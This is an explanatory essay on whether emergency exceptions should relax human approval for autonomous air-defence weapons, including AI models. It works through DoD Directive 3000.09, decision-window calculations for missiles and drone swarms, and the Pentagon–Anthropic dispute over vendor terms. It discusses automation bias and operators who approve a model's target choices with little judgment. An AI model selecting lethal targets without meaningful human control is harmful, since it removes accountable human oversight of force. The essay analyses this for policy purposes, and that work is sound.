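# Emergency exceptions to human approval for military AI in missile and drone-swarm defence

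## What human approval means and what an emergency exception would suspend

Many armed forces have weapons that can find and fire at targets under computer control, and most of these forces have rules about what a person must decide before or while such a weapon fires. An emergency exception relaxes one of these rules when an attack leaves too little time to follow it. The argument for such exceptions comes mainly from air defence, where missiles and drones can arrive faster and in greater numbers than a crew can handle.

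Suppose several hundred drones approach a military base at night from more than one direction. The base has guns, jammers and interceptor missiles, and software that could assign these weapons to drones faster than any crew. Its rules require a person to approve the use of force. The officer on duty has to know whether those rules allow the software to fire on its own. If the best available software is an AI model that nobody has tested as part of a weapon, the officer also has to know whether the base may use it that night and have testers and lawyers examine it afterwards.

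Incidents at bases in the US are milder than this. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a surge of unauthorised drone flights over bases and sensitive sites. Some reportedly involved coordinated swarms that stayed in the air for a long time, and the main fear was spying.

### Three permissions

"Human approval" can mean any of three permissions, which different people give at different times. Public debate tends to run them together.

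Fielding approval is permission to develop a weapon system or put it into service, and officials give it long before any attack. Most American weapons get it through the ordinary purchasing process. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), the main American policy on the subject, also requires a senior review for certain autonomous weapons. Three top Pentagon officials must agree before formal development starts, and three must agree again before the weapon enters service. The directive counts any operational use as fielding, even of a prototype, so a unit that switches on an experimental system during a real attack has fielded it.

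Fielding approval commonly takes months, or years if the weapon goes through full development. Part of it is the authority to operate, the security clearance that software needs before it may run on military networks. *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026) reports that this clearance has taken months for counter-drone systems, and that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has ordered officials to cut that to days or weeks for systems that have passed their tests.

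Engagement approval is a person's decision to fire at a particular target or group of targets. A commander or weapon operator gives it during the attack, with seconds or at most a few minutes to think. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote the autonomy directive, told Schneider in *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth* that whether a human takes part in a decision to use force depends on separate guidance. He said lawyers write that guidance and that it rests on the law of war.

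Commanders at bases inside the United States have had wide discretion since December 2025. According to the Pentagon's fact sheet on the new policy, *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, officials deliberately avoided "overly prescriptive engagement criteria" and gave commanders 60 days to issue their own procedures. But commanders' split-second decisions can still depend on years-old paperwork. The statute that lets bases act against drones in the United States protects "covered" facilities and assets, and the DoD Inspector General (2026) found that in May 2025 the Pentagon's policy office and the military services were keeping separate, conflicting lists of them. Faster software cannot settle whether a base that appears on only one list is covered.

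Vendor permission is what an AI company's contract or terms of use allow the military to do with its model. It matters only if part of the defence runs on a commercial model. The company normally gives permission when it signs the contract, and changing it later means renegotiating. No regulation sets a timetable for that, so the two sides may agree quickly or not at all. Anthropic and the Pentagon failed to agree in their public dispute of 2026.

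Hegseth's order on counter-drone equipment, signed in late September 2026, shows that an exception to one permission does little to change the others. According to the department's release, *Pentagon Orders Faster Counter-Drone Approvals to Defend US Airspace* (2026), officials may now grant interim or time-limited approvals, lawyers should generally finish their reviews within ten days, and a unit that has waited 30 days for an answer takes the matter to Hegseth's office. Vincent reports that Hegseth, in a corrected version dated November 5, told officials to record every delay or denial as a "risk of inaction". The order does not change the rules on operational use. A base might therefore receive a new interceptor in weeks instead of months, but its commander would still decide when to fire it under the existing procedures. If the interceptor's software included a commercial AI model, the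 company's terms would also still apply, because a memorandum to Pentagon staff does not change a supplier's contract.

### In, on and out of the loop

People usually describe engagement approval in terms of a loop. With a human in the loop, the system fires only after a person approves. With a human on the loop, the system fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. The Pentagon calls this an operator-supervised system. With the human out of the loop, nobody can intervene once the system is running.

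Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, would like to drop these phrases. He points out that the directive does not require a human in the loop, and that its drafters left the words out on purpose. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In his view, "the loop" suggests a continuous supervision that even ordinary weapons lack. Once a pilot fires a radar-hunting missile, for example, nobody can call it back, and it later turns on its own seeker. The human judgment comes earlier, from the commander who authorises the mission and the pilot who fires the missile.

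Whether the officer at the base under attack needs an exception depends on what the rule requires. Switching on the automatic defence is enough if the rule means that a responsible person must decide to activate it, but not if it means that a person must approve every shot. Both requirements are commonly called "human approval", so anyone who drafts or judges an exception has to check which one the text of the particular rule, order or contract supports.

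Horowitz's preferred wording has its own weakness, because nobody has clearly defined "appropriate". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes an attempt to fill this gap, a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June 2026. The bill would come close to writing "on the loop" into law by requiring autonomous weapons to allow supervision by operators, include a means to intervene or terminate, and have fail-safe mechanisms for manual control.

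International wording is just as loose. The United Nations expert group on these weapons now refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", according to *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026). At a Geneva conference in November 2026 that could have started treaty negotiations, states agreed only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they left open whether the instrument would be binding.

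### What counts as an autonomous weapon

The U.S. Department of Defense considers a weapon system autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A weapon that attacks only targets an operator has selected is semi-autonomous, even if it tracks the targets, ranks them and times the shots.

The classification therefore depends on whether an operator has selected the targets. Under the directive's glossary, an operator may select a "specific target group", such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but a general class, such as every aircraft of a given model, does not qualify. An operator who marks one incoming formation on a screen and orders the battery to destroy it has arguably selected every drone in it, which would make the battery's operation semi-autonomous. An operator who tells the battery to shoot any drone that crosses the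 fence has not selected a specific target group. The glossary does not include swarms among its examples, and it would be much harder to argue that the operator had selected every drone if a swarm split up and mixed with other traffic.

The definition is silent on how the weapon computes its choice, which is why it covers machines of very different ages. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that the US Navy has carried since 1980, fits it. A crew normally controls the gun directly. When more missiles come in than the crew can track, an operator switches on an automatic mode that picks targets and fires, and Horowitz reports that ships in the Red Sea have used the system against Houthi missiles. He told Schneider that about 40 militaries have deployed autonomous weapons since the early 1980s, often with deterministic software, the kind that gives the same output whenever it gets the same input.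 A battery that took its firing decisions from a frontier model would fit the definition equally well. (A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those sold by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.)

Some scholars think a definition of autonomous weapons this broad is of little use. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call it the "standard view", shared by the Red Cross, Human Rights Watch and the Pentagon, and observe that it includes missile interceptors and even landmines. Britain's defence ministry formerly used a more demanding definition, reserving the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to say that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard proposed in 2022 that an autonomous weapon must be able to change its own internal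 states, and perhaps its own rules of operation, in pursuit of a goal.

Lundgren and Wood reply that a weapon of that kind could never pass the tests the law requires, so the definition implicitly bans it. This seems right for software that rewrites its own rules in the field, a capability Taddeo and Blanchard treat as optional. It is less convincing for software that only changes its internal states, as ordinary programs do all the time.

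Lundgren and Wood would keep the broad definition as a base and add qualifiers to suit each purpose. This is sensible advice for an emergency exception. Its drafters can start from the Pentagon's definition and then specify the permitted targets, the place, the form of supervision, and whether the software may change while in service. A looser text can cover systems it wasn't meant to cover. For example, the definition of *lethal* autonomous weapons that the UN expert group agreed in 2026 depends on whether a system can engage a target in a way that results in loss of life. Lundgren and Wood note that this would include many systems that aim only at machines, because debris can fall on people below.

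Vendors may use yet another vocabulary in their terms. Horowitz complained to Schneider that Anthropic's phrase "fully autonomous weapons" does everyone a disservice because nobody knows what the company means by it.

### Where an AI model could sit in air defence

Dedicated fire-control software already does the fast, narrow work of air defence. It follows a radar track, computes where an interceptor can meet the target, and aims the weapon. It runs on the spot, many times a second, and engineers can feed it the same inputs again and again to check that it behaves. A frontier model is slower and harder to predict. Its advantage is that it can work with mixed and unfamiliar information, and there are four jobs it might plausibly do:

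- fuse radar tracks, camera images and written reports into one picture of the attack;
- tell decoys from real warheads or armed drones;
- assign interceptors, which includes deciding what to leave alone;
- advise the commander, for instance on how many missiles to hold back for a second wave.

Assigning interceptors is target selection if the weapons then fire without a further human decision, and a system that works this way is autonomous. In the other jobs, a person may still make the choice, at least formally. Hepworth and colleagues point out that an AI system that only assembles a picture for commanders neither recommends nor decides anything, though it influences what they think. Sorting decoys is harder to classify because, if the battery ignores whatever the model labels a decoy, the label determines what the defence lets through. An officer who approves the remaining list is then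 approving a selection that the model has largely made.

Horowitz worries more about the advisory role than the others. He expects the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's existing dashboard for senior commanders, to produce increasingly specific recommendations. He told Schneider that the danger is automation bias, the habit of trusting an algorithm more than its reliability warrants. An officer who accepts each suggestion within two seconds formally approves it but adds very little judgment.

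In the same interview, Horowitz said that large language models were not ready to run autonomous weapons and that the Pentagon was not using them that way. He added that nobody had settled how to test such a model for safety-critical work, and that a model running in a distant data centre cannot control a weapon that has no data link. Models have improved since then, which weakens his verdict on readiness more than it solves the testing problem. The point about data links applies more to a drone deep in jammed territory than to a base, which can have buried cables and its own servers. For base defence, the more likely obstacles are the model's speed and the lack of tests.

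### Four forms of exception

The word "exception" also covers several legal devices.

- A categorical exclusion is a rule's own statement that it does not apply to some class of systems or situations, as when the Pentagon exempts operator-supervised defences of staffed bases against saturation attacks from senior review.
- Pre-authorisation is a commander's approval, given before an attack, for a system to engage defined targets under defined conditions.
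- A waiver is a named official's decision to set a rule aside for a particular system and period; the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive senior review for "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) counts among the directive's loopholes.
- Use first with review afterwards means that a unit uses the system before anyone has completed a required check, and someone completes the check later.

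Exclusions and waivers suit fielding approval, because an official can consider them days or years ahead. Pre-authorisation applies to engagement approval, where a human still makes the decision but at an earlier and calmer moment. None of these mechanisms applies to vendor permission unless the company agrees to include one in its terms.

Using a system first and reviewing it later could in principle suspend any of the three permissions, but the consequences would differ. A late review of the decision to field a bad system can still prevent its second use, but a late review of an engagement cannot call back an interceptor. Other emergency procedures also limit use before review. Emergency use authorization, the American procedure for unapproved medical products, requires some evidence before the first patient receives one. Hegseth's 2026 order, though intended to reduce delay, allows interim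 approval only where testing already supports a finding of low or manageable risk.

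## Working out whether a person has time to approve

An exception to engagement approval makes sense only if a person could not give approval in time. Anyone who designs or judges an exception can check this with a short calculation of the time available. That time ranges from none to more than twenty minutes, depending on the incoming weapon and the sensor that first detects it.

### The calculation

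Warning time is the distance at which a sensor detects the incoming weapon, divided by the weapon's speed. The crew cannot spend all of it deciding. They first need a steady track and some idea of what the object is, then the launcher has to react, and then the interceptor has to fly out to its target. The time left over is the decision window:

decision window = (detection distance ÷ speed) − tracking and identification − system reaction − interceptor flight

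An interceptor also has a minimum range, inside which it cannot hit anything. The last useful shot must therefore meet the incoming weapon at or beyond that range, so the defence cannot use the seconds the weapon would take to cover the remaining distance.

Boord and Hoffman use a system reaction time of ten seconds in a textbook example, and the National Academies' *Review and Evaluation of the Air Force Hypersonic Technology Program* (1998) assumed eight seconds for a hypothetical air-defence missile. Boord and Hoffman point out that a missile travelling at the speed of sound covers 3.43 km in ten seconds. At two and a half times that speed, it covers about 8.5 km.

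### A sea-skimming missile

Some anti-ship missiles fly a few metres above the water, where the curve of the earth hides them from a ship's radar until late in their flight. *Using Kill-Chain Analysis to Develop Surface Ship CONOPs* (Smith, 2010) gives the distance to the radar horizon in kilometres as 4.124 × (√antenna height + √missile altitude), with both heights in metres. For a ship similar to an American destroyer and a missile flying at 5 metres, Smith calculates 26.2 km. A missile at Mach 2.5, or about 850 metres per second, covers that in 31 seconds. Military Wiki's *Sea skimming* gives a range of horizon distances starting at 28 km, which would give the ship 33 seconds.

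The short-range interceptor in Smith's model flies at Mach 3.5 and has a minimum range of 1.5 km. It takes 1.3 seconds to fly that far, and the incoming missile would take another 1.8 seconds to reach the ship from there, so the last useful launch is about three seconds before impact. If tracking and system reaction together take ten seconds, the officer has about 18 seconds to decide.

The 18-second figure is generous because it assumes that the interceptor leaves the launcher at full speed and that the ship fires only once. If the crew wants to see whether the first interceptor hits and still have time to fire a second, with ten seconds between the two as in Smith's model, the first must leave about 22 seconds before impact. That is 9 seconds after the missile appears, before the ship has finished reacting. An officer can still take the time to approve the first shot, but the ship then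 can't fire a second if the first misses.

The window also changes from day to day. According to CIMSEC, a forum on naval affairs, the range at which ship radars began tracking a target varied by as much as three to four times across 20 live-fire exercises, with conditions such as temperature, humidity and wind. If the radar began tracking at a third of the expected range, the ship would have 10 seconds of warning instead of 31. An exception based on a decision window should therefore use the window under poor conditions at the actual site.

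Faster missiles can leave no time for a person to approve a response. According to a US Navy solicitation reposted by HigherGov, a low-flying hypersonic missile may be above the ship's horizon for as little as 10 seconds. A ten-second reaction would use all of that time, so the only human decision that can affect the outcome is the earlier one to switch the ship's defences to automatic.

Crews can also waste the time they have. According to a timeline on Station HYPO, a naval history site, the first missile in the 1987 Iraqi attack on the USS Stark took about two minutes to arrive. A lookout saw the launch but mistook it for a distant surface contact. With a minute to go, the officer in charge put the ship's Phalanx gun on standby. The lookout then reported an incoming missile, but nobody told the officer. The crew never fired at the missile. The calculation gives the most time a person could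 have, and a crew that doesn't yet know it is under attack has less.

### A hypersonic missile and the 90 seconds

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, told Pirate Wires (2026) about a harder case he had put to Anthropic during contract talks, with 90 seconds to act against "a missile barrage coming at us at hypersonic speeds". He named no sensor or missile, so nobody can check the 90-second figure directly, but it is plausible. A hypersonic missile travels at least five times the speed of sound, or roughly 1.7 km per second near the ground. At that speed, it covers about 150 km in 90 seconds.

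How much of this time is left for a decision depends on the interceptor. Suppose the defence must meet the missile at least 30 km out and its interceptor averages Mach 3. The interceptor needs about 29 seconds to get there, and the missile would need another 18 to reach its target. Subtracting both, and ten seconds for reaction, leaves 33 seconds. An officer who already understands the situation could approve one shot in that time.

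Michael's argument therefore depends more on the barrage and the need to tell objects apart than on the 90 seconds. SecurityWeek reports him saying that a human operator might not be able to discriminate in such a case, and he told Pirate Wires that AI might be used to separate decoys from warheads and to choose a weapon. These are good reasons to let software sort the targets, but it doesn't follow that the software should also fire without approval, at least against a single missile.

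Hypersonic attacks also differ in how much time they leave for a decision. Space Symposium 365's *Strikes in Ukraine Spotlight U.S., European Deficits in Hypersonic Arms Race* cites a RAND estimate of as little as six minutes' warning. In the Navy solicitation, ships have several minutes against a hypersonic vehicle arriving on a ballistic path, but 10 seconds against the low flyer. An exception for "hypersonic attack" would cover all of these, including some that leave a person time to approve.

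Michael applied the same 90 seconds to Golden Dome, a planned American missile shield that would include interceptors in orbit. Its defenders would try to hit an intercontinental missile while its engine is still burning. Lamb (2026), in *The "Golden Dome"*, a talk to physicists, put this phase at about 170 seconds for a solid-fuel missile, though it could be 150 for one launched at Seattle from the nearest Russian base. Even an automatic system could probably not fire in the first 45 seconds, and would usually need another 30 or more to confirm that the rocket was a missile on an attack path.

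Designers of an orbiting shield can allow more time for a decision, but only by adding many more interceptors. Lamb calculates that with 30 seconds for assessment, the United States would need 4,000 orbiting interceptors to defend against a single missile and 40,000 against ten. An interceptor that leaves after 75 seconds has at most 75 more to catch the missile bound for Seattle. If a person took 15 seconds longer to decide, the interceptor would lose a fifth of its flight time and, by simple geometry, about a third of the area it can reach, so the shield would need about 50% more interceptors. Lamb also warns that so little decision time raises the risk of firing by mistake, so automation does not remove the problem.

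### An intercontinental missile

The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Michael also asked Anthropic whether the military could use its model to help shoot down an intercontinental missile, and describes the time for a decision as "minutes and seconds". Today's defences attack the warhead as it coasts through space, so the decision time is better measured in minutes.

The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) gives a flight time of about 40 minutes from North Korea to Boston. Satellites and forward radars would report the launch within a minute. Suppose the defenders don't trust the rocket's course until it burns out, five minutes after launch, and the interceptor needs ten minutes to reach the warhead and must do so at least a minute before impact. A person would then have up to 24 minutes to approve the interception. The real figure is lower, since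 an interceptor cannot meet the warhead at every point on its path, and crews would like to fire early.

People who work in missile defence describe a shorter window that still leaves time for approval. Ted Hildreth, who then commanded the interceptor battalion at Fort Greely in Alaska, told Vanderbilt University (2008) that the country's senior leaders make the final decision and have only a few minutes to pass it on. A brigade in Colorado relays the permission to Alaska, according to Kimmons (2017). Breaking Defense reports that crews of five soldiers run the fire-control system. In a drill that KUAC (2018) attended, a weapons officer called out that the crew had engaged a threat to Los Angeles, and the crew's director rehearsed reporting the launch of two interceptors to the regional command.

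An attack by one intercontinental missile gives little support for an exception to engagement approval. The defenders are limited more by their supply of interceptors than by time. The American Physical Society says they would fire four or five at each object they could not identify, so their 44 interceptors would be enough for about nine to eleven objects. A model that could pick out decoys would be valuable, and a crew would have time to question its advice.

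The crew approves the launch, but the interceptor's own computer chooses which object to hit, and no soldier approves that choice. The drill does not show this limit on human approval. The interceptor's sensors first see the warhead and the objects around it, as points of light, about a minute before the collision.

### A drone swarm

Drones are slow but can attack in large numbers. Michael's other scenario for Anthropic was a swarm of "hundreds" descending on a sleeping base. He gave no speeds or distances, so these numbers are assumptions. Suppose 200 drones approach at 40 metres per second and the base detects them at 4 km. They arrive after 100 seconds, three times as long as the sea-skimming missile takes. If an operator needs five seconds to approve each shot, they can approve shots at only 20 drones, even ignoring reaction and flight time, and the other 180 get through.

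A person has too little time to make even one decision about the low-flying hypersonic missile, but has plenty of time for one decision about the swarm and must make 200. An emergency exception that refers only to "insufficient time" does not distinguish the two situations, though there are ways to keep a person involved in defending against the swarm.

Before turning to those remedies, the designer should check that the weapons can fire faster than people can approve shots, because only then is there a case for an exception. If the base has one laser that needs five seconds to burn through a drone, it will destroy about 20 drones in 100 seconds with or without human approval. Removing the approval would add risk without destroying more drones. If the base has ten such lasers, it could destroy about 200 in that time, but the lone operator limits it to about 20.

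### Reducing the number of decisions

Software can rank the drones by danger so that the operator uses the 20 approvals on the most dangerous ones. This helps if only a few drones carry explosives and the software can identify them. If all 200 are dangerous, 180 still get through.

*Reinforcement Learning for Decision-Level Interception Prioritization in Drone Swarm Defense* (2025) describes a simulated defence of this kind, in which a trained program chooses which drone each weapon should target and its ranking can go to a human operator. A simulation gives little evidence of how well the ranking would work against an enemy who makes decoys look dangerous.

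One approval can cover a whole formation. If the swarm arrives in eight formations, an operator can spend ten seconds on each, twice as long as before, and finish in 80 seconds. The defence might then still count as semi-autonomous.

With group approval, one mistake covers 25 aircraft instead of one. The operator has to judge whether everything in the formation is hostile, and whether that will still be true when the last shot is fired. A friendly drone could stray into the formation, or the formation could break up. *Guarded Swarms in the Loop* (2026) offers a partial solution in its design for defending ports and other coastal sites. The software launches a response only when it has both a confirmed threat and a supervisor's authorisation, which applies to that threat and expires after a set time. A group approval could work the same way, covering only the tracks on the operator's screen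 at that moment and expiring after, say, 30 seconds. Drones that joined later would need a new approval.

*GURU* (2026) describes a programme by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, instead of the usual practice of having at least one operator per aircraft. The commander set the aims and limits, and the aircraft flew themselves. This suggests that one person may be able to handle the workload of supervising a group of machines, but flying is a different task from deciding what to shoot at.

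Ten operators, each taking five seconds per approval, could approve shots at all 200 drones in time. They would have to be awake and at their screens when the attack came, so covering three daily shifts would take at least 30 trained people at every base. They would also need some way to divide the targets among themselves. *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems* (2026) discusses a contest between drone swarms flown by American military academies. Drones did better when a central program gave each a different target than when each chased the nearest enemy. Human operators who each picked the nearest drone would presumably waste shots in the same way. Extra operators would not help against a single fast missile, because they would not make the one approval any faster.

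Earlier detection helps most against the single missile. A Navy award summarised by InKnowVation (2021) suggests that an airborne radar could detect a low-flying hypersonic missile 50 to 60 seconds before impact instead of 10. The extra 40 seconds or more could give a person time to decide. Against the swarm, 40 more seconds would allow only eight more approvals.

A single operator would need 1,000 seconds to approve engaging all 200 drones one at a time, so the base would have to detect them at 40 km. Increasing the radar's power is a poor way to reach that range. By the radar equation that Smith uses, range grows with the fourth root of signal power, so ten times the range takes ten thousand times the power. Raising the sensor is easier where the horizon limits detection. Against a target at 300 feet, according to CSIS's *Extending the Horizon*, a sensor 10 feet off the ground has a range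 of about 25 nautical miles, and one on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet has a range of 144. But even 25 nautical miles is 46 km, so a base that detects small drones only at 4 km is probably limited by their faint signatures, which a balloon does not change.

A commander can also give zone approval, which pre-authorises fire inside a defined block of air for a limited period. This takes one decision however many drones arrive, and it also works against fast missiles. But the defence would then count as an autonomous weapon system.

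How well the commander can judge depends on what else might enter the zone. The commander can have good reason to believe that anything flying in is hostile over empty sea or in closed airspace, but has much less reason to believe it beside a civilian airport or when friendly drones are returning from patrol. Group approval is therefore the better first choice against a swarm that holds its formations, with zone approval kept in reserve for a swarm that scatters.

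### Whether five seconds is enough

The swarm example allowed five seconds for each approval, the same as the most specific proposal for a legal minimum. In April 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, asked Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement. Commanders could waive the rule for mission necessity if they notified Congress. The rule would not apply to defensive systems that cannot tolerate any delay.

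The group bases the five-second figure on research into situational awareness, a person's grasp of what is happening around them. It says people need at least about three seconds to form even a minimal picture. Their understanding keeps improving until about seven seconds, after which extra time helps less and less. The group calls five seconds a conservative minimum, well short of ideal.

The two studies the group cites are weak support for a rule about weapons. One is a laboratory study of drivers in automated cars. The other, which is closer to the problem, compares aids for telling friend from foe in combat. A driver who has worked out where the other cars are is only at the point where an air-defence officer starts to decide. The officer still has to consider whether the track might be an airliner, whether the software might be wrong, and what happens if nobody fires.

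The group argues that when an engagement lasts ten seconds or less, as when a Patriot battery mistakenly shot down a British Tornado in 2003, an operator cannot absorb and override a recommendation, and manual control means little. Yet its proposed five-second minimum would permit such engagements. The group would probably reply that five seconds is a floor and that longer is better. It does concede that operators also need training, well-designed screens and a command culture that expects them to question the machine.

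For air defence, the exclusion matters more than the number. The group gives no test for "time-critical", and a navy could easily apply the term to all its missile defences. The calculation gives a narrower test. The sea-skimming missile left about 18 seconds if the defender fired only one shot, so a person could take five seconds to decide, but there would be no time for a second shot. Defence against the low-flying hypersonic missile would need the exclusion because there was no time for a decision, while defence against the intercontinental missile would not need it.

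Whether an operator has time to approve fire against the swarm depends on whether the five-second minimum applies to each drone or to each formation. If it applies to each drone, one operator can approve fire on only 20 and the defence fails. If it applies to each formation, the operator has twice the time required. A statute would have to specify which applies, and also that a countdown does not count as a decision. Software that displays a target for five seconds and then fires unless somebody objects gives a person time to decide but does not require a decision.

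Whether an operator can exercise judgment in five seconds, rather than just press a button, depends largely on what they already know. Someone who has watched a formation approach for a minute and ruled out friendly aircraft can use five seconds to confirm that nothing has changed. Someone who has just woken up, or is on the fifteenth approval in a row, can do little more than press the button. A base can test its operators by including friendly aircraft and false tracks in drills without warning and counting how many the operators refuse to shoot. If they approve shooting at nearly all of them when given five seconds but catch most of them when given fifteen, five seconds is too short for that crew and that screen, regardless of what the statute allows.

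## What current US policy already allows without an exception

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not require a person to approve each shot when an operator-supervised battery defends a base or a ship. It also exempts such a battery from the senior review that other autonomous weapons must pass. Anyone drafting an emergency exception should work through the directive first, because defending against some of the attacks cited in favour of an exception doesn't require one.

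### Judgment without a human in the loop

The directive's requirement of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is a design rule that developers must meet when they build a weapon. A second rule, on use, requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and to follow the law of war, the weapon's safety rules and the rules of engagement (the orders that set out when a force may fire).

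Neither rule specifies when a person must exercise judgment. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term, because the right level of judgment can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. According to the Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), a human must assess the surroundings and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. At the base under attack, the officer would make that decision by switching the battery to automatic, with some knowledge of what else is in the air.

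Pentagon officials sometimes describe the policy differently. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quoted one in June 2026 as saying the department maintains in the directive that a human operator "has always been in the loop". The directive contains no such rule. Horowitz attributes the confusion to two different loops, one for authorising the mission and one for approving each shot. Somebody always authorises the mission, but individual shots don't need approval. If a commander does require approval of each shot, the requirement may come from a local order or a rule of engagement, which an exception would then have to change.

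The directive does restrict automatic fire in other ways. Testing must give "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will finish its engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and that if it cannot, it will stop or get further input from the operator. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the original 2012 directive, writes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023) that this means the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. A zone approval with no boundary or no expiry time would be hard to reconcile with that requirement.

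### Which weapons need senior review

The directive includes a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs senior review. It comes down to four questions:

1. Has the weapon already passed senior review without changing substantially since, or does it work only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends occupied installations or crewed platforms against time-critical or saturation attacks, and fires only at materiel?
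3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that defends remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles or vessels, and fires only at materiel?
4. Does it apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only to materiel?

If any answer is yes, the weapon goes through the ordinary purchasing process. Otherwise, the senior officials must agree before the department may develop or field it.

A weapon that also has an autonomous mode does not count as semi-autonomous, so it does not qualify under the first question. Scharre gives the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot as examples of weapons with several modes. A battery whose crew normally approves each formation, but can switch to automatic in a crisis, has to qualify under one of the other questions.

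For air defence, that will usually be the second question. The chart abbreviates the rule, and the full text of the exclusion has five conditions:

- An operator supervises the weapon, and its design lets that operator end an engagement, even after a malfunction, "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".
- The weapon selects and engages materiel targets, which Scharre explains as equipment and not people.
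- Its task is local defence.
- It intercepts an attempted time-critical or saturation attack.
- It protects either an installation with personnel, as a static defence, or a platform with people on board, such as a ship.

The weapon does not have to be on the base it protects. Scharre points out that the 2012 version required people to be in the same place as the weapon, where they could shut it down by hand, and that the 2023 version dropped this requirement. A base may now control interceptors several kilometres away over a network. The supervisor then needs a working data link to stop them, and an attacker may try to jam it.

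The directive does not define "time-critical" or "saturation." Both can be defined using the decision window. An attack would be time-critical if the window is shorter than a person needs to make one decision, and a saturation attack if it requires more decisions than the crew can make before the weapons arrive. But nothing requires a military service to use tests this strict.

### The swarm and the missile on the flow chart

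In the example of 200 drones approaching a base, if the crew approves fire at one formation after another and the battery has no automatic mode, the weapon is semi-autonomous and passes on the first question. If the commander gives zone approval instead, the battery is autonomous and must pass on the second. It passes because the drones are materiel, people live on the base, the defence is local and 200 drones are more than the crew can handle one by one, provided somebody is watching and can stop the battery. The "sleeping base" in Emil Michael's scenario therefore qualifies only if a trained operator is awake.

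How much damage that operator can prevent depends on how fast the weapons destroy targets. Suppose ten lasers each destroy a drone every five seconds, and the operator takes ten seconds to notice that friendly drones have strayed into the zone and to stop the battery. By then the lasers could have destroyed 20 aircraft. The directive does not set a number at which damage becomes unacceptable, so the battery's designers have to choose one and show that an operator can stop the battery before the damage reaches it.

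A ship facing a sea-skimming missile also passes the second question. So does one facing the low-flying hypersonic missile that leaves it only 10 seconds, too little time for a supervisor to contribute to the decision to fire. The definition of supervision concerns the ability to stop an engagement that has gone wrong, such as one against a friendly helicopter, and the speed of a real missile doesn't affect that ability. The choice of weapon does affect it, because an operator can cut short a burst from a gun but cannot recall an interceptor unless it was built to accept an abort command.

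Whether the exclusion covers Michael's hypersonic barrage depends on what the missiles were aimed at, which he did not say. It applies if the target was a base or a ship, but probably not if it was a city, because a city is not a military installation and a shield over a whole country is hardly "local defense". Orbiting interceptors that fired by themselves, as some designs for Golden Dome might require, would therefore need senior review. That requirement is still a weak argument for an emergency exception, because the shield will take years to build and officials can review it in the meantime.

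Today's defence against intercontinental missiles probably counts as semi-autonomous, even though the interceptor itself picks the object it hits. The directive allows this kind of terminal guidance as long as an operator keeps control over which targets or specific groups of targets to engage.

### Changing one fact at a time

A battery loses the exclusion and needs senior review if nobody supervises it, or if an operator can watch it but not stop it. A system that only jams drones could run unattended without senior review, because the fourth question does not include a supervision requirement.

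Replacing the drones with piloted aircraft probably wouldn't change the result on the chart. The 2012 directive ruled out "selecting humans as targets", and Scharre says the newer phrase "materiel targets" is the same in substance. He lists aircraft among the objects that such weapons may target, without requiring that they be uncrewed. The text gives little support to the reading that shooting at a piloted aircraft counts as targeting its pilot. The danger is still much greater when aircraft are piloted. In 2003, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado and killed its crew. A drafter who wants automatic fire only at uncrewed targets would have to write that limit into the pre-authorisation or the rules of engagement.

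The wording on static defence does not cover a force on the move, because such a force is not an installation. Crewed vehicles can still qualify as platforms with people on board. Soldiers on foot are neither an installation nor a platform, so an autonomous weapon meant to protect only them would need senior review. A weapon that guarded an unoccupied depot would also need senior review.

The directive is most permissive about defending uncrewed vehicles. Scharre notes that the exclusion for defending them omits the condition about time-critical or saturation attacks. A supervised automatic gun could therefore defend a robot boat against one slow drone without senior review, while the same gun on an occupied base qualifies only if it is there to meet time-critical or saturation attacks. The directive gives no reason for the difference, which is hard to justify if the exclusion rests on necessity,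 since losing a robot boat matters less than losing a barracks.

Attacking the enemy's launchers might end a barrage sooner than intercepting its missiles, but the exclusion covers only interception. If an operator selects a particular launcher, the strike needs no senior review because the weapon is semi-autonomous. If the operator instead sends drones to hunt for any launcher in a district, they need the review because they are choosing targets from a general class, which makes them autonomous weapons. A commander cannot avoid the review by using a weapon fielded for base defence, because the directive requires the heads of the combatant commands to ensure that nobody uses or modifies a weapon outside the exclusions without specific approval.

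### An untested model on the night of the attack

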